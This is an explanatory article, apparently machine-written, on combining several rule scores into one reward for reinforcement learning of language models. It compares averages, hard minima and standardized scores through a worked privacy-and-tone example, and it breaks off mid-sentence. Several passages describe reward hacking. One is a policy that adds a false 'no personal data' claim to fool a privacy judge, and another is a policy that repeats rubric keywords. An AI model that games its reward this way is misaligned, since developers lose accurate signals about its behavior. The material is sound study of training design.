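# Minimum and Soft-Minimum Aggregation of Rule Scores in Language Model Training

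## Rule scores and how they train a language model

Minimum and soft-minimum aggregation are two ways to combine several scores into a single reward when training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually want a response to follow several written rules at once, such as being accurate, protecting people's privacy and keeping a civil tone. They can score each rule separately, but the standard training algorithms accept only one number per response, so developers must choose a formula, called the aggregation, to combine the scores. The usual choice is a weighted average. A hard minimum keeps only the lowest score, and a soft minimum is a smooth formula that lies between the average and the hard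 minimum.

### Rule models

A rule model takes a prompt and a response and returns a rule score, a number that measures how well the response obeys one written rule. A higher score always means better compliance.

One way to build a rule model is to train a classifier on human labels. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes such a classifier for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system. People marked whether a conversation broke a given rule, and DeepMind trained a language model to reproduce those judgements as a Yes or No. The rule came at the end of the input text, so the classifier could process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule, which meant extra rules needed little computation. The classifier output the probability of a violation, and one minus that probability gives a rule score.

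A single reward model can also output several scores. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a shared network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A separate small "head" for each attribute then computes that attribute's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The heads add little computation, but they all depend on the same list.

Many developers now prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge instead of training one. The judge prompt in *AutoRule* (2025) contains one rule and asks whether the response obeys it and does so concisely. A rule that does not apply counts as satisfied. Small choices like these affect the score. For example, a long-winded response can fail a rule that has nothing to do with length. A judge may answer only yes or no, which becomes 1 or 0. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*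 (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues got a finer-grained score by using the probabilities that the judge assigned to "yes" and "no".

### Averaging the scores

With M rules, each response has a list of rule scores r_1, …, r_M. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, define an aggregation rule as any function that maps such a list to a single number. For the weighted average the function is

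R = (w_1·r_1 + … + w_M·r_M) / (w_1 + … + w_M)

where the weight w_j sets how much rule j counts.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this formula to rubrics, which are checklists written for one particular prompt. A language model generated 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria per prompt and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (apply the right formula, and recommend about 150 milliequivalents rather than the 780 that the formula yields), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that gives the safe dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the patient's data, both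 labelled important, scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores higher, at 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards method adds rule scores to an existing reward. Mu and colleagues break a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language, and a fixed language model grades each one. For requests that the policy should refuse outright, this gives 15 graded statements and five summary features. The total reward is the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of these 20 numbers. In the main experiments, a fitting procedure looks for weights under which the total reward correctly ranks the synthetic responses in each set of four (for a refusal, typically one ideal, two flawed and one with forbidden content). Although the total is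 a sum, the summary feature for an "ideal" response multiplies the probabilities of the statements it requires, so it drops when any one of them fails. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) computes the weights from the prompt instead of fixing them, so that safety counts for more when the prompt invites an unsafe answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still give the plain weighted sum as the basic rubric reward. They name Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production models whose technical reports point to rubric-like criteria, though the reports often document the practice only in part.

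### From scores to an update

Many experiments on combining rule scores use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used to train a reasoning model. One round goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16.
2. The rule models score every response, and the aggregation turns each response's scores into one reward. The group now has rewards R_1, …, R_G.
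3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

   A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

   where std is the standard deviation. A_i is the group-relative advantage of response i.
4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Mu and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need.

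The formula depends only on differences between rewards within the group, so adding 0.1 to every reward has no effect, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. *FIPO* (2026) also points out that GRPO assigns a response's single advantage identically to every token (a word or piece of a word), whatever that token contributed. If a response gives nine correct sentences and then discloses somebody's phone number, the update makes all ten sentences more likely or all ten less likely.

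Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard practice was to subtract this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that the update reduces. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the divergence by 0.04. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) used the same coefficient when training on medical and scientific rubrics, and a much smaller one, 0.001, when training models to call software tools.

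The penalty matters more in some settings than in others. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without it collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors rising over training. That experiment trained models from scratch and measured drift from the latest batch's policy, so the result is evidence about training stability more than about the value of staying near a trusted starting model. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it discourages drift towards better answers as much as equal drift towards answers that merely score well.

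The rule models enter this process in a limited way. Leaving out the KL penalty and a clipping step that limits the size of each change, the update follows

(1/G) · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y_i to prompt x, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The derivative passes through the policy and nothing else. The rule models and the aggregation formula contribute only to A_i, which is a plain number by the time the update uses it. A rule model can therefore be a program, or a commercial model behind an interface, such as the gpt-4o-mini judge of Gunjal and colleagues.

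The policy gets no gradients from a rule model, so it can find a flaw only by producing a response that the rule model overrates, either by chance or through a small variation on what it already does. By contrast, someone attacking an image classifier can differentiate the classifier to compute which pixels to change. A flaw in the rule model has no effect on training until a sampled response triggers it. If that response also outscores the responses it is compared with, the update reinforces it exactly as it would a real improvement.

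### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose an assistant has to follow three equally weighted rules: be accurate, reveal no private information and keep a courteous tone. The policy generates four responses to one prompt, and the rule models score them.

| Response | Accuracy | Privacy | Tone | Average | Advantage under the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | +0.58 |
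| C | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.58 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.617 | −1.73 |

Response A is correct and discreet but rude. B is decent on every count. C is an excellent, polite answer that gives away someone's home address. D is a slightly worse B. Under the average, A, B and C receive the same reward and so the same advantage, and the update reinforces the privacy breach in C exactly as strongly as it reinforces B. It also pushes hard against D, which breaks no rule badly. (A hard minimum would give C a reward of 0.2, the lowest of the four.)

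With equal weights, the score lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all become the same number, so the policy update treats them identically. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. It happens because of compensation, where a high score on one rule makes up for a low score on another. Montero and colleagues call the result constraint neglect, and both Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured real losses from it in training.

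Giving privacy more weight makes losses on it harder to offset, but not impossible. Doubling the weight separates B, which stays at 0.70, from C, which falls to 0.575, below D. However, a gain of 0.2 on accuracy still offsets a loss of 0.1 on privacy, so a response with perfect accuracy and tone and a privacy score of 0.4 again ties with B at 0.70. A weight of 10 would prevent most such trade-offs, because scores cannot exceed 1 and gains on the other two rules could not make up for a serious breach. But those two rules would then have so little influence that an improvement of 0.08 on privacy would offset a fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.1.

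### Reward hacking and the two senses of "weakest"

All the scores in the example are correct, including the privacy model's 0.2 for C, but averaging let C's scores on the other two rules compensate for it. Reward hacking here means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Suppose C had kept the address but added a sentence saying that it contained no personal data, and the privacy model had given it 0.9. C's average would rise to 0.93 with the address still in it. Shan and Shao list this kind of behavior as surface pattern matching, where a policy repeats a rubric's keywords without doing what the rubric requires. Changing the aggregation can prevent compensation but cannot by itself correct the mistaken 0.9.

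Research papers define reward hacking differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the measured reward with a true reward, the one the developers care about, and calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the expected measured reward while lowering the expected true reward. Li and colleagues apply this definition to the combined reward, so an average that leads the policy to favour responses like C over responses like B can count as hacking even if every rule model is right. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as occurring when the optimized policy gets less true reward than the policy it started from.

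Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies that choose responses at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result applies to every useful aggregation formula, including the minimum. The theorem shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but it doesn't establish whether training will ever move from one to the other. That depends on which responses the policy samples and how easily each rule model makes mistakes.

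"The weakest rule" can therefore mean two things. It can mean the lowest-scoring rule for a given response, which varies by response (tone for A, privacy for C). It can also mean the rule whose model is most likely to give high scores to responses that break the rule. This second kind of weakness is a property of the rule model, and the natural measure of it is the false-positive rate, the share of rule-breaking responses that the model accepts.

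Rule models can differ considerably in reliability even when one language model does all the grading. Mu and colleagues' largest grader agreed with human labels 99.6% of the time on whether a response contained threatening language, but only 82.9% of the time on whether it fully complied with the request. These figures don't separate wrongly accepted responses from wrongly rejected ones, and they come from examples that no policy had optimized for a high score. They are therefore at best a rough guide to which rule model would fail first during training.

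An aggregation formula uses only the scores. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that their soft minimum therefore concentrates on the lowest score whether the policy did badly or the rule model made an error. Suppose that in the example the tone model is easy to fool and the privacy model is not. Response A scores lowest on tone, so a cheerful opening line might raise that score while the rest of the response stays just as rude. Response C scores lowest on privacy, and that score will rise only if the address is removed.

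## What a hard minimum does to the training signal

A hard minimum sets a response's reward to its lowest rule score:

R = min_j r_j

where j runs over the M rules. In the example, response C, the polite and accurate answer that gives away a home address, gets 0.2 for its privacy score, and perfect accuracy and tone would leave its reward there. Within a single response the minimum rules out compensation altogether, which doubling the weight on privacy did not.

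### One rule carries all the weight

A simple way to compare aggregation formulas is to change one rule score slightly and see how much the reward changes. Under the weighted average, the derivative of the reward with respect to a rule's score is that rule's share of the total weight, whatever the response. Under the minimum, the derivative is 1 for the lowest-scoring rule and 0 for every other rule. Response A (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) has derivatives (0, 0, 1) and response C has (0, 1, 0), so the rule that affects the reward can differ between responses.

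Response B scores 0.7 on all three rules, and at such a tie the ordinary derivative does not exist. Lowering B's accuracy by 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.01, but raising it by 0.01 does nothing. The usual substitute is a subgradient (strictly a supergradient, because the minimum is a concave function). This is any list of weights g_1, …, g_M such that, for every other list of scores s_1, …, s_M,

min_j s_j ≤ min_j r_j + Σ_j g_j·(s_j − r_j)

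The condition holds for any non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are zero on every rule scoring above the minimum. The right-hand side then reduces to Σ g_j·s_j, a weighted average of the new scores, which cannot be smaller than the lowest of them. For A, the only such weights are (0, 0, 1). For B, (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) both work, and the policy can raise B's reward only by improving all three scores at once.

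Policy training never calculates this derivative, because the update treats the reward as a plain number. The focus on one rule instead affects how responses are ranked. The algorithm ranks each response by its lowest score, which is tone for A, privacy for C, and accuracy and tone for D, tied at 0.6. It therefore compares A's 0.3 for tone directly with C's 0.2 for privacy, which makes sense only if the rule models share a scale.

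For the four responses, the minima have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.206.

| Response | Lowest score | Advantage under the minimum | Advantage under the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct and discreet, but rude) | 0.3 (tone) | −0.73 | +0.58 |
| B (decent on every rule) | 0.7 (all three) | +1.21 | +0.58 |
| C (excellent, but leaks an address) | 0.2 (privacy) | −1.21 | +0.58 |
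| D (slightly worse than B) | 0.6 (accuracy and tone) | +0.73 | −1.73 |

Unlike the average, the minimum gives all four responses different scores, and it discourages the privacy breach most strongly. It also reinforces D, the response that averaging discourages most, even though B scores higher than D on every rule.

D's positive advantage depends on the other responses in the group. Once the policy mostly writes answers like B, D's advantage in a group of three Bs and one D is −1.73, the same as under averaging. Early in training, when most samples break some rule badly, the minimum favours mediocre answers that break none.

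With the hard minimum, Response A's accurate and discreet sentences become less likely along with its rude ones, because every token in a response shares one advantage. Averaging the rule scores would have made all of these sentences more likely. The policy has to learn from other samples that tone was the problem.

### What the minimum leaves unprotected

Suppose A's accuracy and privacy scores both fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Its lowest score would still be 0.3, and no response's advantage under the minimum would change. Yuan and colleagues' profile aliasing, in which different score lists become the same reward, therefore also occurs under the minimum. The minimum gives the same reward to lists with the same lowest score, just as the average does to lists with the same total. Gains above the lowest score also leave the reward unchanged. For example, if B's accuracy rose from 0.7 to 1.0, its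 reward would stay at 0.7.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, recall a standard result about weighted sums. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximizes the sum cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. If an objective has zero weight, the policy may miss a chance to improve on it without losing on any other. A hard minimum gives zero weight to every rule except the lowest-scoring one, so it can give two responses the same score even when one is better on several rules and worse on none.

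Under a hard minimum, the other scores can fall without lowering the reward, but only until one reaches the lowest score. This limit rises as the policy improves its worst score, but it stays low if that score is stuck. If the tone model gives 0.3 to nearly everything the policy writes, either because the policy cannot do better or because the tone model is too strict, the accuracy and privacy scores can fall from 1 to 0.3 without lowering the reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may still keep them high.

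This effect is stronger with yes-or-no scores. The minimum is then a conjunctive reward over the whole list: 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric of Gunjal and colleagues, the weighted average gave 0.81 to an answer with an unsafe dose and 0.74 to one with the safe dose but some missing explanation. The minimum gives both 0, so the unsafe answer no longer scores higher, but the policy gets no signal that the safe one is better. A conjunctive reward over only the two essential criteria would give 0 to the unsafe answer and 1 to the safe one, but it would ignore all the other criteria.

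All-or-nothing rewards also leave many groups without a signal, because identical rewards produce zero advantages. Suppose a response meets each criterion with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With 7 criteria, as in Gunjal and colleagues' shorter rubrics, a response meets all of them 21% of the time, and only about 2% of groups of 16 contain no complete success. With 20 criteria, as in their longer rubrics, a response meets all of them 1.2% of the time, and 83% of groups contain none. The policy learns nothing from those groups, although some responses in them may have met 19 criteria and others 12. In practice, responses tend to meet or miss criteria together, which would make complete successes more common than this calculation suggests. Experiments have directly measured the share of groups without a signal.

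### Minimum per response or minimum of averages

A hard-minimum reward trains the policy to maximize E[min_j r_j], the average of each response's lowest score. Here r_j is a response's score on rule j, and E is the expected value over prompts and the policy's responses. Averaging each rule's scores before taking the minimum gives min_j E[r_j] instead, which is the policy's average score on its worst rule.

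The average of the minima is never larger than the minimum of the averages, and the proof is short. For any response and any rule k,

min_j r_j ≤ r_k

because the lowest score cannot exceed any particular score. Taking expected values on both sides gives E[min_j r_j] ≤ E[r_k]. This holds for every k, including the rule with the lowest average, so

E[min_j r_j] ≤ min_j E[r_j]

The two are equal only if the same rule scores lowest, or ties for lowest, in essentially every response, so they differ when different responses fail on different rules.

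The gap matters because it lets a policy trade one rule off against another across responses. One policy might write A half the time and C half the time, while another always writes a response that scores 0.5 on every rule.

| Policy | Average accuracy | Average privacy | Average tone | Minimum of averages | Average of minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half C | 0.925 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
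| Always 0.5 on every rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum of averages is higher for the mixed policy, even though every answer it gives is either rude or a privacy breach. Compensation now happens between responses instead of within a response, because C's excellent tone makes up for A's rudeness and A's discretion makes up for C's leak.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning met this problem before language model researchers did. They call averaging first "scalarized expected returns" and combining first "expected scalarized returns". *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the order makes no difference for a linear formula, such as a weighted average, but can change which policy is best for a nonlinear one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme case in which the formula multiplies two objectives. One policy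 has the higher average on both objectives but scores zero in every episode.

The right order depends on who bears the consequences. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), averaging first suits a user who benefits from many runs of a policy, while combining first suits one who depends on a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. A leaked address is similar, since the person who lives there gains nothing from other responses that leave it out. But for a rule about typical length or running cost, a good average may be all the developer needs.

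### Worst-case weights as a game

The lowest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average:

min_j x_j = min_w Σ_j w_j·x_j

where w ranges over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. No weighted average can fall below the lowest number, and putting all the weight on that number reaches it. Maximizing a minimum is therefore a two-player game, in which one side chooses the policy to make the weighted reward high and the other chooses the weights to make it low.

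Which of the two minima the game involves depends on when the weights are set. It is each response's lowest score if the weights can differ for every response, and the lowest average score if one list of weights has to cover all the policy's responses. Most published methods that use worst-case weights use a single list, so their results are only indirect evidence about a hard-minimum reward.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for language models. Its objectives are the preferences of different groups of people, and it uses the egalitarian principle from social choice theory that society should maximize the welfare of whoever is worst off. At each step, the algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy using only that group's reward model. In a small experiment with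 GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 standing in for human judges. Under the preferences of the second of two user groups, the max-min policy beat the base model in 60.0% of comparisons. A policy trained on a single reward model won 45.1% when the first group outnumbered the second ten to one in its data. Part of that difference comes from the data, since the max-min method learned its reward models from equal numbers of users. With an even split, the single-reward policy won 52.0%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 8 percentage points. The evaluation had only 50 prompts.

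*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) solves the game during generation and leaves the model unchanged. The method samples several candidate continuations, 16 blocks of 16 tokens each in the main tests. Learned value functions predict each candidate's final score on each objective. The method then solves for the worst-case weights, keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value, and moves on to the next block.

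The game provably has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At the equilibrium, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has a higher value. A parameter λ sets how much the objectives count relative to staying close to the original model. As λ increases, the weights shift from nearly even to mostly on the worst objective.

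The equilibrium policy has a revealing form. It multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation z by

exp(λ·Σ_g w*_g·V_g(z))

and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here V_g(z) is the predicted score on objective g and w* are the equilibrium weights. Once the weights have settled, this is the best policy for an ordinary weighted sum. A continuation with a low value on one objective can still win through a high value on another. Worst-case weights balance the objectives overall, but they leave compensation within a response in place.

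The same holds for methods that put a floor under each rule's average score. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) maximize helpfulness while requiring the policy's average score on each safety property to beat the original model's by a set margin. They give each requirement a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and calculate the best weights before training. They then train once on helpfulness plus the weighted safety scores. The reward for each response is just this sum, because the floor applies to the average.

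Son and colleagues tested their method on 1,024 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the original model's response. Their method won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this comparison alone does not establish an advantage. The gap was clearer on the reward models that the method was optimizing, where its worst-case reward was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for equal weights.

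#### Training on the lowest average

Son and colleagues also describe a version for training, Maxmin-GRPO. For each prompt, it averages each objective over the group of responses, selects the objective with the lowest average, and calculates all the advantages from that objective alone. In the running example, the group averages are 0.79 for accuracy, 0.61 for privacy and 0.64 for tone, so only privacy determines the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation as before gives A an advantage of +1.12, B +0.34, C −1.61 and D +0.15. The rude answer, A, receives the strongest reinforcement because it has the highest privacy score, whereas a hard minimum for each response would have given it a negative advantage.

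Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found another problem with optimizing the lowest average when they trained one model on several reasoning tasks and tried to maximize accuracy on the worst one. For a fixed policy, the worst-case weighting puts all the weight on a single task. During training, the weight jumped to whichever task was currently worst and stayed there until another fell behind. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, received almost no weight after the early steps.

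A per-response minimum can train the policy on more rules at once, since A's reward can come from its tone score while C's, in the same group, comes from its privacy score. But if the same rule scores lowest in every response, the two methods become identical and the policy trains on that rule alone.

Ramesh and colleagues' remedy raises a task's weight when its accuracy is low or has stopped improving. They also correct for groups whose responses all get the same reward, which provide no training signal. These groups were much more common for some tasks than for others, so a task could have a large weight and still contribute little to the update. With nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the worst task was 16 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant that already discards groups without a signal. In a separate test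 on mathematics, science and pattern puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat DAPO by 12.6 points on the worst task.

These gains are substantial, but in the nine-task experiment, putting more emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check, which Ramesh and colleagues give as the condition under which their reweighting is reliable. A low score on such a task is a real failure by the policy, whereas a rule model may give a low score by mistake, and the same reweighting would then focus training on that mistake.

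#### An adversary that chooses preferences

Lee and colleagues apply worst-case training to a different quantity, the preference weights given in the policy's prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They aim to train a single model that serves every such preference well. Earlier methods drew the training preferences from a fixed distribution, which can neglect the hard ones. Suppose one policy does better than another by Δ on most preferences and worse by Δ on a hard region that training samples with probability ε. If ε is below one half, the first policy's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)·Δ, but its worst case is lower by Δ. For example, if the hard region makes up 10% of samples and Δ is 0.2, the first policy's average is 0.16 higher even though it scores 0.2 lower in the hard region.

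Their method, MAESTRO, therefore moves the sampling towards the preferences that the policy currently serves worst. The adversary does this by adjusting a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of weights that add up to 1. A cap on how concentrated the distribution can become keeps some training on neighbouring preferences. Sampling only the single worst preference would credit improvement at that point alone, and the sampling would jump whenever another preference became the worst, much as the task weights did for Ramesh and colleagues. As the cap rises, the objective approaches the strict worst case.

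On prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, the return at the worst-served preference was 0.760 when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 0.407 for the next best method. When they were humour and helpfulness, it was 1.084, compared with 0.665. These are averages over five training runs, and the differences are many times the spread between runs. There was no gain on a summarization task. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the task's two objectives, which hardly conflict, so no preference was much harder to serve than another.

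MAESTRO protects neglected trade-offs between rules, but its reward under each preference is still a weighted sum, so a response can make up for a bad score on one rule with a good score on another.

#### Choosing responses by their lowest score

Son and colleagues ran one direct test of the per-response minimum, but they used it to select responses rather than to train a model. They sampled complete responses, scored each with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, and kept the response whose lower score was highest. With 16 samples, the selected responses won 52.6% of the worst-case comparisons judged by GPT-4o, against 57% when they chose by the average of the two scores. Choosing by the lower score had done better with 8 samples, winning 54.2%.

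They attributed the decline to the harmlessness model, because choosing by harmlessness alone got worse in the same way. Lee and colleagues, who trained against a harmlessness model of the same name, may have found the underlying flaw. Their harmlessness model gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model not used in training penalized the same refusals. In Son and colleagues' test, choosing by helpfulness alone won 58.5% of the comparisons, even though a response had to be both helpful and harmless to win.

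## Putting rule scores on a common scale

Suppose a developer replaces the tone model with a stricter one that scores every response 0.3 lower. Under the average, each reward in the running example falls by 0.1, and the advantages stay the same because they depend only on differences between rewards. Under the minimum, A's reward falls to 0, B's to 0.4 and D's to 0.3, while C's stays at 0.2 because privacy is still its lowest score. C, which leaks an address, now outranks A, which is rude, and C's advantage rises from −1.21 to −0.17, although neither the responses nor the privacy model changed. With a strict enough tone model, tone would be the lowest score for every response, and the other rules would have no effect on training.

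An offset like this cancels under an average, and a weight can correct a scale that is too wide or too narrow. But a minimum requires the levels of the scores to be comparable across rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same contrast for combining different people's welfare. Ranking options by total welfare requires only comparable units, meaning that a one-point gain counts the same for everyone, while ranking them by the welfare of the worst-off person requires comparable levels, meaning that we can say whether one person is worse off than another.

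Some language-model judges can give much higher scores than others for the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Using a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. A developer who uses different judges for different rules, or upgrades only one of them, could create similar gaps without noticing, although grading essays is not the same as checking rules.

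Reward models trained on pairs of responses, where a person has marked the better one, have no fixed zero. Training fits only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not affect the training loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum of several such models "meaningless" if their constants differ. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as Sparrow's rule classifier, do not have this problem.

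### Probabilities and log-odds

A rule model that estimates a probability p of compliance can output either p or its logit (log-odds), ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes a logit of 0, and logits have no upper or lower limit. The table leaves out accuracy and shows what happens if the privacy model outputs probabilities while the tone model outputs logits.

| Response | Privacy, probability | Tone, probability | Tone, logit | Minimum of the two probabilities | Minimum with tone as a logit |
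|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

A and C swap ranks again. When the tone model's probability is below 0.5, its logit is negative, so the tone score determines the reward however serious the privacy breach is. Above about 0.73, the logit exceeds 1, so the privacy score always determines the reward.

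Converting both scores to logits restores the original order, B, D, A, C. Applying the same increasing function to every rule's scores never changes how the minimum ranks the responses, but it can change how the average ranks them. The average of two probabilities also gives B, D, A, C, but the average of two logits gives B, C, A, D, because C's very high tone score counts for much more. The minimum is therefore less sensitive than the average to which scale the rules share, but it still depends heavily on all the rules using the same one.

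### Standardizing within the group

One way to get a common scale without any labelled data is to compare each rule score with the scores that the same rule model gave to the rest of the group:

z_ij = (r_ij − mean_j) / std_j

Here r_ij is response i's score on rule j, and mean_j and std_j are the mean and standard deviation of rule j's scores over the group. Each rule's scores then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting the mean removes a strict model's offset and the arbitrary constant for each prompt that Eisenstein and colleagues had to remove through training.

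Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, based a training method called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization on this step. GRPO adds up the raw scores and standardizes the total, whereas GDPO standardizes each score before adding them up, then standardizes the sums over the whole training batch. This last step keeps the size of the updates steady as the number of rewards grows. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also used the rewards' variances to even out their contributions.

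The change matters when the raw scales differ. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, a correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward was 0 or 1, so correctness could change the total six times as much as format could. Montero and colleagues call this scale dominance. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. With 3 billion parameters, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. When trained using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an image generator trained on a preference score and a yes-or-no checklist. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but GDPO improved both.

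The results on mathematics are more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained three models with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens, then tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. On the AIME competition problems, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points with all three models, but all three scored lower than before training, when their answers had usually exceeded the limit.

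All these experiments add up the standardized scores, so compensation remains. In the running example, standardizing even makes it worse.

| Response | Accuracy | Privacy | Tone | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.79 | +1.12 | −1.45 | +0.46 | −1.45 (tone) |
| B | −0.61 | +0.34 | +0.27 | 0.00 | −0.61 (accuracy) |
| C | +1.14 | −1.61 | +1.34 | +0.87 | −1.61 (privacy) |
| D | −1.31 | +0.15 | −0.16 | −1.33 | −1.31 (accuracy) |

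Response C, which breaches privacy, now has the highest sum. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rule less influence when its scores are spread out, and C's leak spread out the privacy scores. Ranking responses by their lowest standardized score still puts C last, which is one reason to combine standardizing with a minimum, as Montero and colleagues do with their soft minimum. But D, whose accuracy of 0.6 was tolerable, now scores almost as badly as the rude response. The lowest score now measures how far a response falls below the rest of the group, so the developer can no longer tell from it whether the response broke the rule.

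Standardizing also enlarges differences that may be trivial. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standardizing turns both into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. When scores are noisy and close together, much of the enlarged difference is noise. That paper's method subtracts the group mean but multiplies by a fixed number instead of dividing by the standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both the quality and variety of responses when training used a learned reward model, but made little difference in mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

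### Priority weights before and after

A developer who wants privacy to count double might multiply its scores by 2. If the multiplication comes before standardizing, it does nothing. For any positive weight w,

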